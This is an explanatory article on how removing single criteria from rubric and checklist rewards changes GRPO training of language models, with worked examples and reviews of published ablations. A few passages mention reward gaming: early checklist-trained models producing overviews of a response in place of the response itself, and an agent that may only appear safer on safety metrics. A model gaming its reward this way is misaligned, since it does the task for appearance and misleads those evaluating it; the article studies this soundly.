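# Ablating single criteria in rubric and checklist rewards for language-model training

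## What is a rubric reward, and what does it mean to ablate one criterion?

A rubric reward is a method of scoring a language model's answers during training. A person or another language model writes a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A grader checks each answer against the list, and a fixed rule combines the results into a single number, which training tries to increase. The term comes from education, where a rubric is a marking scheme. A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are mostly yes-or-no questions.

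In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the well-rewarded ones become more likely. This works well on mathematics and programming because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. For tasks where no such program exists, such as giving medical advice, the usual substitute has been a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and outputs one score with no explanation. A rubric can also fill this gap, and its score is a sum, so anyone can look up which items an answer earned.

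Because a rubric reward is a sum, a developer can remove one term, train the model again, and see which behaviour disappears. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation. In principle, ablations could show what each criterion in a rubric does to the model, but how well this works depends on how the sum is used in training.

### One medical question through the loop

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example from their medical training data. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood is far too acid, with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer multiplies the base deficit by the body weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because a rapid correction carries risks of its own. Working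 from that answer, a language model wrote seven criteria for this one question. In shortened form they are:

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | Important | 4 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before the adjusted dose | Important | 3 |
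| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

During training the policy, which is the model under training, produces several answers to the question. Each of them is a rollout. The grader, usually another language model, returns a verdict on every criterion for every rollout: 1 if the criterion holds, 0 if it does not. An aggregation rule then combines the verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule in a form that allows for negative weights:

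$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the verdict on it. A rollout earns the weight of each desirable property it has and each undesirable property it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has.

Suppose the policy produces three rollouts. The first meets every criterion except commenting on the severity of the acidosis. It earns 21 of 23 possible points, including 1 for avoiding the pitfall, so its reward is 0.91. The second applies the formula to the patient's values and recommends giving all 780 mEq, with no warning. It earns 8 points, for a reward of 0.35. The third consists only of "about 150 mEq over four hours" and earns 6 points, for a reward of 0.26. The bare but correct answer therefore scores below the dangerous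 one, even though each line of the rubric looks reasonable on its own.

Adding up points also loses information about which criteria a rollout passed. A rollout that passes only the formula criterion gets the same reward as one that passes only the dosing criterion, 5 points before the pitfall is counted. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to fixed points for this reason. They also object that the points express how much a criterion should count, not how well its verdict separates the rollouts the policy is currently producing.

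An algorithm uses the reward to update the policy, most often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead compares rollouts for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the rollout's advantage. Training makes every token in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself. For the three rollouts above, the advantages are about 1.40, −0.55 and −0.85, so training pushes the policy towards the first answer and away from the other two, most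 strongly away from the short correct one. Gunjal and colleagues used the same calculation with 16 rollouts per prompt, which gave finer comparisons.

### Where criteria, weights and verdicts come from

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the method, developed at OpenAI to control how a chatbot refuses unsafe requests. The team split the desired behaviour into short propositions about a response, such as that it contains a brief apology or that it uses judgmental language. They used one set of propositions for requests the model should refuse outright, another for requests that call for a gentler refusal, and a third for requests it should fulfil. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. To set the weights, the team generated four responses of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts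 and adjusted a linear function until the total reward put them in the right order. That total included the score of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, so the rules corrected an existing reward rather than replacing it. The team then trained the chatbot on the total reward with PPO.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the rubric became the whole reward and the criteria became specific to each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using reference answers as a guide. The example above has numerical weights, but the main experiments set each criterion's weight by its type: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Pitfalls were reworded as things the response avoids, so no weight was negative. In explicit aggregation, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each criterion separately, and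 the reward was the weighted average of its verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the same model read the whole rubric and gave the response one overall score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall, but it produces no verdicts on individual criteria, which makes it harder to trace behaviour to them.

The other method of that year, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, differs at almost every step. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, drew 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, they collected responses of varying quality and asked a large model to list the ways a response could fail and weight each item's importance from 0 to 100. The grader scored every item from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where code could test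 an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, they included a small program's result in the average. They trained the model with direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. They sampled two responses per instruction, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. Removing a criterion from this pipeline can change which pairs survive the filter as well as which response wins.

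Language models write most training rubrics because hiring people to write them is expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark that many rubric experiments use for evaluation. With generation automated, rubric rewards have spread quickly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, by Shan and Shao (2026), finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four large Chinese model families: Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The DeepSeek report describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify. Such reports often document the practice only in part, so public evidence on the effects of single criteria comes mainly from smaller research models.

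### Four operations under one name

The word "ablation" covers several operations on a rubric reward, and they do not answer the same question.

Deletion removes the criterion's text from the rubric. The grader for the bicarbonate question would then receive six lines instead of seven. The reward loses a term, and the grader's prompt also changes, which may alter its verdicts on the remaining six lines. Under implicit aggregation, deletion is the only way to remove a criterion, because there is no separate term to leave out.

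Masking lets the grader read and judge every criterion but keeps one verdict out of the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, do this at random. At each training step their method ignores a random share of a prompt's criteria, while the grader still judges all of them in one call. With $s_k$ for the verdict and $m_k$ for a switch that is 1 when criterion $k$ counts and 0 when it does not, the reward becomes

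$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All rollouts for a prompt share the same switches within a step, since otherwise GRPO would compare scores from different rubrics. Yang and colleagues flip the switches at every step to stop the policy from exploiting criteria that never change. Holding one switch at zero throughout training would instead give a leave-one-out ablation, which compares a run without that criterion to a run on the full rubric. The grader still records verdicts for the masked criterion, so the experimenter can track how the behaviour changes once it is no longer rewarded.

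Reweighting keeps the criterion but changes how much it counts. Masking is the special case in which the weight falls to zero. Intermediate weights can show whether a behaviour fades gradually or persists until the weight is close to zero. However, changing one weight also changes every other criterion's share of the total. If the weight on the safe dose falls from 5 to 1, the total falls from 23 to 19, and the formula criterion's share rises from 22% to 26% even though its own weight stays the same.

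Finally, an experimenter can remove a whole category of criteria. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, on rubrics with four dimensions: the safety of the tools an agent chooses, the safety of the inputs it passes to them, the safety of its reply, and its helpfulness. Each dimension contains several yes-or-no criteria and has a weight between 0 and 3, where 0 switches it off. Programs check every criterion except the one on refusals, which needs a judge model, so switching off a dimension leaves most of the other verdicts unchanged. A language-model grader given a shortened rubric might judge the remaining criteria differently.

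### What counts as one criterion

Most published ablations remove categories of criteria because each criterion in a prompt-specific rubric is written for a single prompt. The criterion requiring "about 150 mEq over the first four hours", for example, belongs to one question out of some 20,000. Removing it would slightly change the reward on 16 rollouts each time that question came up, and no evaluation could detect the difference. To get a measurable effect, an experimenter has to remove something that recurs across prompts, which may be a wording, a template or only a label.

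A single criterion is easiest to ablate when its wording recurs across prompts. Yang and colleagues point out that large rubric collections repeat many generic lines, such as "well-organized". A policy can satisfy that line on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, so removing the line should have a visible effect. Viswanathan and colleagues added the same requirement to all of their checklists after early models learned to produce overviews of a response instead of the response itself. Even this shared requirement asks for two things, a direct answer without padding and a tone that suits the context, so ablating it would remove both.

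Criteria built from the same template differ in wording but ask for the same kind of behaviour. In *RUBAS*, for example, one template checks whether the agent called a required tool, and each scenario fills in the name of the tool. Criteria that share only a label have much less in common. The medical data of Gunjal and colleagues contain 20,215 Pitfall criteria, about one per question, which share little except that each describes a mistake. An experiment that removes them all measures the average effect of thousands of different warnings, so it cannot isolate the effect of the warning about bicarbonate.

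### The effect an ablation is meant to measure

Once the experimenter has settled what to remove, the target can be stated exactly. Let $B$ be the rate of some behaviour, for example the share of answers to a fixed set of new medical questions that say when to seek emergency care. Let $\pi_{\text{full}}$ be the policy after training on the whole rubric and $\pi_{-k}$ the policy after the same training without criterion $k$. The effect of the criterion on that behaviour is

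$$\Delta_k(B) = \mathbb{E}\,[B(\pi_{\text{full}})] - \mathbb{E}\,[B(\pi_{-k})]$$

Both cases must use the same starting model, prompts and length of training. The expectation is an average over repeated training runs, because two runs with the same rubric produce somewhat different policies. Mu and colleagues say that results after reinforcement learning often have high variance, and they average five late checkpoints for every score. This smooths the variation within a run but doesn't measure the variation between runs.

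The final training rewards of the two policies cannot serve as $B$ because they come from different rubrics, so their scales differ. A fair comparison scores both policies with the same measure, preferably one that neither has trained against. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three strong models from different developers, which judges responses only for evaluation. Such a panel, or a single stronger grader used the same way, is a reference grader.

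A criterion's effect also depends on the rest of the rubric. Suppose training with the full rubric raises the emergency-care rate from 40% to 70%, and training without the emergency-care criterion still raises it to 65%. The criterion's effect is then 5 of the 30 percentage points gained. The other 25 came from other parts of training, perhaps a criterion that asks for complete advice.

An ablation gives a clean result if the behaviour described in the criterion becomes clearly weaker and everything else the experimenter measures stays the same, within the noise between runs. A change in something not covered by the criterion is an off-target effect. For example, if the line about explaining the partial correction were removed from every rubric of that kind, the result would be clean if the model explained its cautious first dose less often but still recommended the right dose, showed its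 working as before and wrote answers of the same length.

Rubric authors aim for this kind of separation. Chen and colleagues list division into mutually independent units as one of a rubric's defining properties, and Gunjal and colleagues require that a grader be able to assess each item in isolation. But one sentence can satisfy two items even when a grader judges them separately. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that writes out 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 meets the formula criterion, mostly meets the criterion on showing the steps, and contributes to the one on using the patient's values. Together, these three criteria are worth 11 of the 23 points. Removing the criterion on showing the steps still leaves two criteria, worth 8 points, that encourage the policy to show them.

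## What changes in the training signal when one criterion is removed?

Removing a criterion changes the rewards of individual rollouts, but GRPO updates the policy using advantages, which compare rewards within the group of rollouts for a prompt. A criterion can influence the model only if some rollouts in the group score higher on it than others, so the effect of removing it depends on the whole group and on the rest of the rubric.

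### The advantage as a sum over criteria

Suppose the policy produces $G$ rollouts for one prompt. Let $g_{ik}$ be the verdict on criterion $k$ for rollout $i$, and let $\bar g_k$ be the share of rollouts that meet the criterion. The weighted total for a rollout is $S_i = \sum_k w_k g_{ik}$, and its reward is that total divided by the rubric's total weight $W$. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives

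$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{1}{W}\sum_k w_k\,(g_{ik} - \bar g_k)$$

The centred verdict in brackets is positive for rollouts that meet the criterion, negative for those that do not, and zero when every rollout receives the same verdict. The formula also covers negative weights. The rule from Mahmoud and colleagues gives points for avoiding a fault instead of deducting them for committing it. This adds the same constant to every rollout's reward, and subtracting the mean removes it.

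GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This equals the standard deviation of the weighted totals, $\sigma_S$, divided by $W$, so $W$ cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(g_{ik} - \bar g_k)}{\sigma_S}$$

A rubric's total weight therefore doesn't affect training, as long as it is the same for every rollout in the group. Lowering the weight of the dosing criterion in the bicarbonate rubric gives the formula criterion a larger share of the total, but that larger share doesn't in itself affect training.

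Some reward rules use a different divisor for each rollout, so removing a criterion that every rollout passes can still change the update. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on a reward that subtracts fails from passes and divides by the number of criteria that apply to the rollout. If one rollout passes one criterion and fails one, and another passes two and fails two, both score 0. If we add a criterion that both pass, they score 1/3 and 1/5. If these were the only two rollouts, GRPO would turn this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1. The paper's main method prevents this by dropping any criterion that no rollout in the group fails.

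The standard deviation does not cancel. When criterion $j$ goes, its term disappears from the numerator, and the spread of the totals changes too:

$$\sigma_{-j}^2 = \sigma_S^2 - 2w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_j, S) + w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g_j)$$

Removing a criterion leaves the other criteria's terms in the numerator unchanged but changes their shared divisor, so the pressure on each of them changes by the same factor, $\sigma_S/\sigma_{-j}$. *CorrGRPO* (2026) similarly describes GRPO with several rewards, where the rewards' variances and covariances set the divisor and their relative weights remain in the numerator. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, treats the division as a hidden weight on the whole group and warns that this weight can distort training when developers use each reward's scale to express its priority.

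The squared advantages in a group add up to $G$ unless all the totals are equal. Removing a criterion therefore leaves the overall training signal as strong as before, but now the remaining criteria determine all of it.

This holds only if the trainer divides by the standard deviation. With two rollouts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, and with more it adds other distortions. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) omits the division from its experiments for these reasons. Without the division, $W$ matters again. Renormalising a shortened rubric of positive weights multiplies every remaining term by $W/(W-w_j)$, whereas adding up raw points leaves the remaining terms unchanged. *MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) instead standardise each reward separately before adding them up. Removing one term then doesn't rescale the others,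 except through a last step in GDPO that normalises the sums across the batch.

### Four answers about a feverish child

Consider a question about a child with a fever and a rubric with three criteria. The answer should say when to seek emergency care (A, weight 2), explain how to treat the fever at home (B, weight 1) and use plain language (C, weight 1). The policy produces four answers:

| Answer | A | B | C | Total | Advantage, full rubric | Without C | Without B | Without A |
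|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +1 | +1 |

With the full rubric, the totals have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.118. Two answers that differ only in B have advantages 0.89 apart (1/1.118), and two that differ only in A have advantages 1.79 apart (2/1.118).

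Criterion C is saturated because all four answers meet it. Dropping it lowers every total and the mean by one point and leaves the spread the same, so no advantage changes.

Dropping A changes the totals to 1, 2, 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first answer, which has the emergency advice but no home treatment, goes from +0.45 to −1, and the second goes from −0.45 to +1. The pressure on emergency advice falls to zero, as the experimenter intended, because training makes one of the two answers that contain it more likely and the other less likely by the same amount. However, meeting B now gains 2 instead of 0.89, although B's weight hasn't changed. A model trained this way might well give more advice on home treatment. This off-target effect would come from the arithmetic, not from any connection between the two topics.

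Dropping B has a milder effect. The value of meeting A rises from 1.79 to 2, and the second and third answers become indistinguishable.

These figures depend on the other verdicts staying the same, which is true of masking but not necessarily of deletion. They also use the population standard deviation, while *MatrixReward* (2026) uses the sample version, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$. In a group of four, the sample version would shrink every advantage by 13% and leave the comparisons unchanged.

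### Written weight and influence

C carries a quarter of the reward weight but contributes nothing to the advantages. When criteria vary independently, each one contributes $w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)$ to the variance of the total reward, where $p_k$ is the share of rollouts that meet it. In the fever example, A has 50% of the weight and contributes 80% of the variance, while B has 25% of the weight and contributes 20% of the variance.

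A criterion with a lower weight can even be more important than one with a higher weight. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts meet a criterion with weight 5, and 8 of 16 meet one with weight 3. The heavier criterion contributes 1.46 to the reward variance and the lighter one 2.25. Failing the heavier criterion still lowers a rollout's reward more, but only one rollout fails it, so many more pairs of rollouts differ on the lighter criterion.

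Fixed weights ignore how well the policy currently meets each criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) points out that a requirement the policy already meets reliably keeps its share of the reward, and one it often fails gets no extra weight. *Focal Reward* (2026) compares fixed weights with the room for improvement on each criterion and finds that many poorly met criteria have small weights, while some nearly mastered ones have large weights. Several methods, including POW3R, therefore adjust the weights during training. POW3R, which Yazdani and colleagues use as a baseline in their experiments, favours criteria whose verdicts currently vary.

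The weight of a saturated criterion does not affect the advantage in the formula above. A reweighting baseline in *RuACT* (2026) leaves that weight unchanged and two variants of *MatrixReward* set it to zero, but both choices give the same advantage.

### Unexplored and suppressed criteria

A criterion also has no influence when every rollout fails it. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a criterion unexplored. It calls a criterion suppressed when some rollouts meet it, but training makes most of those rollouts less likely for other reasons.

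Their example has four criteria worth 3, 3, 1 and 1 points, and four rollouts that score 6, 4, 4 and 3. No rollout meets the fourth criterion, so it is unexplored. The second and third rollouts meet the third criterion, but each misses one of the 3-point criteria and gets an advantage of −0.23. Training therefore makes both rollouts less likely, including the parts that met the third criterion. A criterion counts as suppressed if the advantages of the rollouts that meet it add up to less than zero, or if they add up to exactly zero and no more than half of the group meets it.

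A suppressed criterion still affects the advantages. Without the third criterion, the second and third rollouts would have advantages of −0.58 instead of −0.23, so the criterion was reducing their penalty. Removing it also has the unusual effect of increasing the divisor, because rollouts that meet a suppressed criterion tend to have low totals, and taking away their points spreads the totals further apart. In this example the standard deviation rises from 1.09 to 1.30, so meeting the first criterion raises a rollout's advantage by 2.31 instead of 2.75. Removing a suppressed criterion therefore weakens the pressure to meet all the others, whereas dropping A in the fever example strengthened it.

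Xia and colleagues measured how often unexplored and suppressed criteria occurred when they trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, using eight rollouts per prompt. Depending on the model, subject and stage of training, between 70.1% and 91.9% of prompts had at least one unexplored criterion. Suppressed criteria affected 25.3% to 29.9% of medical prompts and 5.7% to 8.1% of science prompts. These rates fell little during training. For example, the share of medical prompts with suppressed criteria fell from 29.0% in the first hundred steps to 25.3% in the last hundred for the larger model.

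Three graders judged the same rollouts for 64 medical prompts. They found unexplored criteria in 75% to 88% of the prompts and suppressed criteria in 25% to 34%, so the choice of grader did not explain the result. Filtering the data probably raised the figures for unexplored criteria, because the team had first discarded every prompt on which a related model scored above 0.9.

A model may be able to meet an unexplored criterion. When Xia and colleagues showed the model the criteria it had missed and let it revise its answer, the best of four revisions met between 43% and 64% of them. So if an ablation finds that removing an unexplored criterion has no effect, the reason may be that the criterion never had an opportunity to influence training.

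CriPO tries to recover both signals. For unexplored criteria, it trains the policy to imitate the predictions it makes when given the missing requirements. For suppressed criteria, it tries to identify the tokens in a low-scoring rollout that meet the criterion, then shields them from the penalty or rewards them. However, 44.3% of the tokens it selected were line breaks, punctuation and other structural marks. The larger model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 69.1 with plain GRPO to 72.4 with CriPO. This suggests the lost signals mattered, but CriPO's answers were also longer, and the average doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

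### Influence shifts during training

A criterion's influence changes during training because its pass rate changes as the policy learns. Pass rates can also differ widely between criteria before training starts. Gandhi and colleagues wrote a fixed rubric of 21 criteria for AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent completes tasks by writing code. In 720 rollouts from the untrained model, 81.8% failed the criterion on keeping passwords and other secrets out of the output, while 2.8% failed the one on using permitted tools. Training used groups of six rollouts. If failures were independent, all six would pass the tools criterion in about 84% of groups, so that criterion would rarely have any influence even in the first step.

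The other criteria soon followed, and the average pass rate on the fixed rubric reached the mid-90s within about 25 of the 100 training steps. Most of the early rise came from a few difficult criteria, above all the one on secrets. In the run that combined the fixed rubric with credit for individual steps, the share of rollouts without a mix of passes and fails rose from 23.6% in the first ten steps to 91.9% in the last 25.

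Surprisingly, this early saturation did little harm to performance. When Gandhi and colleagues instead generated new criteria throughout training, without crediting individual steps, the task completion rate rose from 81.1% to 82.1% on the standard test but fell from 60.5% to 59.3% on the harder one. Each method had one training run, so differences this small could be noise.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also finds that fixed rubrics saturate at the maximum score. When all rollouts in a group receive the same total, it is almost always because they satisfy every criterion, and rarely because they fail every one. This is compatible with the many unexplored criteria in CriPO, because rollouts that all fail one criterion can still differ on the others.

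A saturated criterion can matter again later. If the policy in the fever example started to use jargon, C would begin to separate the answers, and the full rubric would push the policy back towards plain language. A policy trained without C would not get that correction. Dropping C could therefore change the final model, even though it makes no difference for those four answers.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tracked different kinds of criteria while briefly training a model with 4 billion parameters. They used 321 prompts with detailed instructions, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts. Criteria on style, phrasing and format improved most, while some on content and facts remained unmet. One plausible explanation is that a small model's formatting varies between rollouts, so training can favour the better versions, but none of its rollouts contain facts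 it has not learned. The run does not test this explanation, and format may simply be easier for the grader to detect than facts. The evidence is also thin, since they sorted the criteria by keywords and used four groups of rollouts per checkpoint.

In the same run, the average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. The result of an ablation could therefore depend on which of these steps is used to compare models. Even the rise is uncertain, because the team chose step 25 for its high score on those same prompts. When a second grader judged fresh answers from the models before and after the rise, the gain was only 0.023 and could have been chance.

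### What an omitted criterion does to the gradient

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a rubric lacks a criterion it should have, rather than removing one. In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and earn full marks, although one adds an accurate but unnecessary remark about solubility. The reward therefore doesn't favor the more focused answer.

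To generalise from such cases, they assume that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of verdicts on a complete set of criteria. The rubric contains some of these, with the correct weights, and omits the rest, whose weights form the vector $w_I$. Let $g_U$ be the gradient of the true reward, meaning the direction in which an ideal update would move the model's parameters $\theta$, and let $g_R$ be the gradient of the rubric's reward. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $o$, their result is

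$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The first factor measures how strongly the probabilities of answers respond to changes in the parameters. The second is the total size of the omitted weights. In the proof, subtracting the mean of $Y$, the missing part of the reward, does not change the expected gradient. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the error to the first factor times the standard deviation of $Y$. Since every verdict is 0 or 1, that standard deviation cannot exceed the second factor.

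The same argument applies to an ablation if the full rubric replaces the true reward and the omitted set contains only criterion $j$. In that case, the intermediate step is more informative than the final bound. For a single prompt, the standard deviation of $Y$ is $|w_j|\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, which is zero for a saturated or unexplored criterion and at most half the written weight.

However, the result applies to a simpler algorithm than the one Rezaei and colleagues use in their experiments, because it takes the plain gradient of the reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the fever example, dropping A leaves the plain gradient for B unchanged but more than doubles it under GRPO. The bound also covers only one update from one policy. After hundreds of updates, the policies trained with and without the criterion produce different rollouts, with different pass rates on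 every criterion.

Their experiments support the broader idea that omitted criteria matter. During training, a language model compared the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and turned the differences into new criteria, about eight per prompt. Adding these to rubrics written by people raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 46.4% to 55.0%. But adding the general requirements that Viswanathan and colleagues attach to every checklist lowered it to 44.4%. The bound guarantees a better gradient only when the added criteria belong to the true set, which developers cannot check directly.

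## What happened when models were trained with one group of criteria left out?

Rezaei and colleagues retrained models after adding criteria, but other teams have retrained them after removing criteria, usually to check that each part of their method was worth keeping. These experiments are the most direct evidence of how removing criteria affects the trained model, though all of them removed whole groups of criteria rather than single ones.

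Training a model without a group of criteria can show whether the group is useful, meaning that the model scores better on some test when trained with it. It can also help with attribution, which means identifying the behaviour the group produced and checking whether it is the behaviour the criteria describe. Most published experiments were designed to test only usefulness.

### Four safety dimensions, removed one at a time

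Loye and colleagues ran the most complete experiment. They trained one agent on all four dimensions of their rubric and four more on three dimensions, leaving out a different one each time. GPT-5.1 wrote the 2,353 training tasks and their rubrics. Of these tasks, 2,000 were harmful, 118 benign and 235 sensitive, meaning the request was legitimate but a mistake could do real damage.

The safety score is 100 minus the average risk on four benchmarks. One covers general agent failures, one openly malicious requests, and two prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the agent's prompt or the data its tools return. The utility score comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

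| Dimension removed | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Response safety | 72.1 | Almost unchanged |
| Tool-use safety | 78.4 | Almost unchanged |
| Argument safety | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4 |

Loye and colleagues do not name the model they used for this test. It was almost certainly Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, because the scores with no criteria removed match their results for that model. They report a single run for each variant, although one run took only about 3.5 hours on eight GPUs.

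For three of the four dimensions, removal had the effect the name suggests. Removing response safety, which covers the agent's final answer to the user, lowered safety by 12.0 points, and removing tool-use safety lowered it by 5.7. Utility barely changed in either case, so the effect of both removals seems limited to safety, at least on these two broad measures. Removing helpfulness lowered utility by 2.1 points and raised safety slightly, as one would expect if the agent refused more often.

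The argument-safety criteria check the inputs that an agent passes to its tools, for example that no input contains a password or that an amount lies between 0 and 1,000. Surprisingly, removing these criteria raised the agent's measured safety by 6.2 points. It also lowered utility by 3.8 points, more than removing the helpfulness criteria did.

The loss of utility is fairly easy to explain. A function call with the wrong inputs fails, so criteria that check inputs train part of the skill that the utility benchmark measures. The rise in safety is harder to explain, but Loye and colleagues suggest that the agent may only appear safer on these metrics while it gets less training in choosing suitable inputs.

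Their main results show how this could happen. Training GLM-4.7-Flash, another open model, with direct preference optimization reduced its utility to zero. Its average risk was 6.9%, the lowest in the comparison, because an agent that cannot use its tools can do little harm with them. The agent trained without argument safety was far more capable than that, but a slightly clumsier agent could still fail to carry out some attacks. If the model was Qwen3-8B, the size of the gain also supports this explanation. Its risk was already close to zero on two of the four benchmarks and 16.3% on a third. Even if that third figure had fallen to zero, attacks on the remaining benchmark, which tests instructions planted in the prompt, must have succeeded at least 8 percentage points less often. However, those attacks still succeeded 64.8% of the time against a different broken version of GLM-4.7-Flash,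 so poor tool use doesn't guarantee protection.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to arguments, is that removing argument safety increased the pressure to meet the other safety criteria, just as removing one criterion in the fever example made the others count for more. Loye and colleagues do not report how often each agent met the criteria of each dimension. Those rates would help to decide between these explanations.

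The grader's judgment probably did not cause the surprising result, because a model judges only the refusal criterion, which belongs to response safety. The more likely causes are how the policy responded to the new reward, how the benchmarks measure safety, or chance variation between runs.

The weights were a poor predictor of the size of the effects. On harmful tasks, tool-use safety has a weight of 3.0, response safety 2.5, argument safety 0.5 and helpfulness 0. On sensitive tasks, tool-use safety has a weight of 2.5 and response safety 1.5. Yet removing tool-use safety did less than half as much damage as removing response safety. One possible reason is that the instructions for writing rubrics called for a refusal on harmful tasks and, in most cases, a ban on tool calls. An agent that refuses usually makes no tool calls, so the response criteria can largely substitute for the missing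 tool criteria. The tool criteria are a weaker substitute for the response criteria, because an agent can make no tool calls and still write a harmful answer.

Loye and colleagues also compared two ways of setting these weights. In one version, a language model chose the weights for each task when it wrote the criteria. In the other, all tasks of the same type shared fixed weights. Across three models, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, while utility differed by at most 1.0 point in either direction. The researchers chose the fixed weights, which are simpler and easier to reproduce. Changing the weights had less effect on utility than removing argument safety or helpfulness, though the generated weights may have been similar to the fixed ones.

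### Removals that barely changed the score

In two other studies, leaving out a whole type of criterion made almost no difference. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. A language model again wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The researchers compared the full rubrics with three reduced versions, which left out the Pitfall criteria, left out the labels marking each criterion's importance, or kept only the Essential criteria.

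In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on about 10,000 questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects. Their rubrics contain factual criteria, which check intermediate and final results, and process criteria, which check whether the reasoning follows the essential steps. They trained the model with both types and with factual criteria alone, first using ordinary GRPO and then using their own extension of it.

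| Study | Left out | Full rubric | Reduced rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Pitfall criteria | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Importance labels | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| Gunjal and colleagues | All but Essential criteria | 37.2% | 34.9% |
| Bi and colleagues, ordinary GRPO | Process criteria | 53.7% | 53.5% |
| Bi and colleagues, extended method | Process criteria | 55.8% | 55.2% |

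The percentages in the two studies come from different tests and are not comparable with each other.

Gunjal and colleagues conclude from the drop to 34.9% that a broad range of criteria works better than the essentials alone. But the essentials accounted for most of the improvement over a simpler reward: a model trained on a single score for how well its answer compared with the reference answer reached only 31.7%.

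For the pitfalls, Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model cannot easily predict another model's mistakes. Its warnings may then be too vague or irrelevant to penalise anything. If so, these criteria were probably saturated, but the paper does not give the pass rates during training that would confirm it. The pitfall criteria may also have changed the answers in ways that cancelled out in the total score. Scores on HealthBench's five separate axes could show this, but the paper reports them for the main models and not for the ablation.

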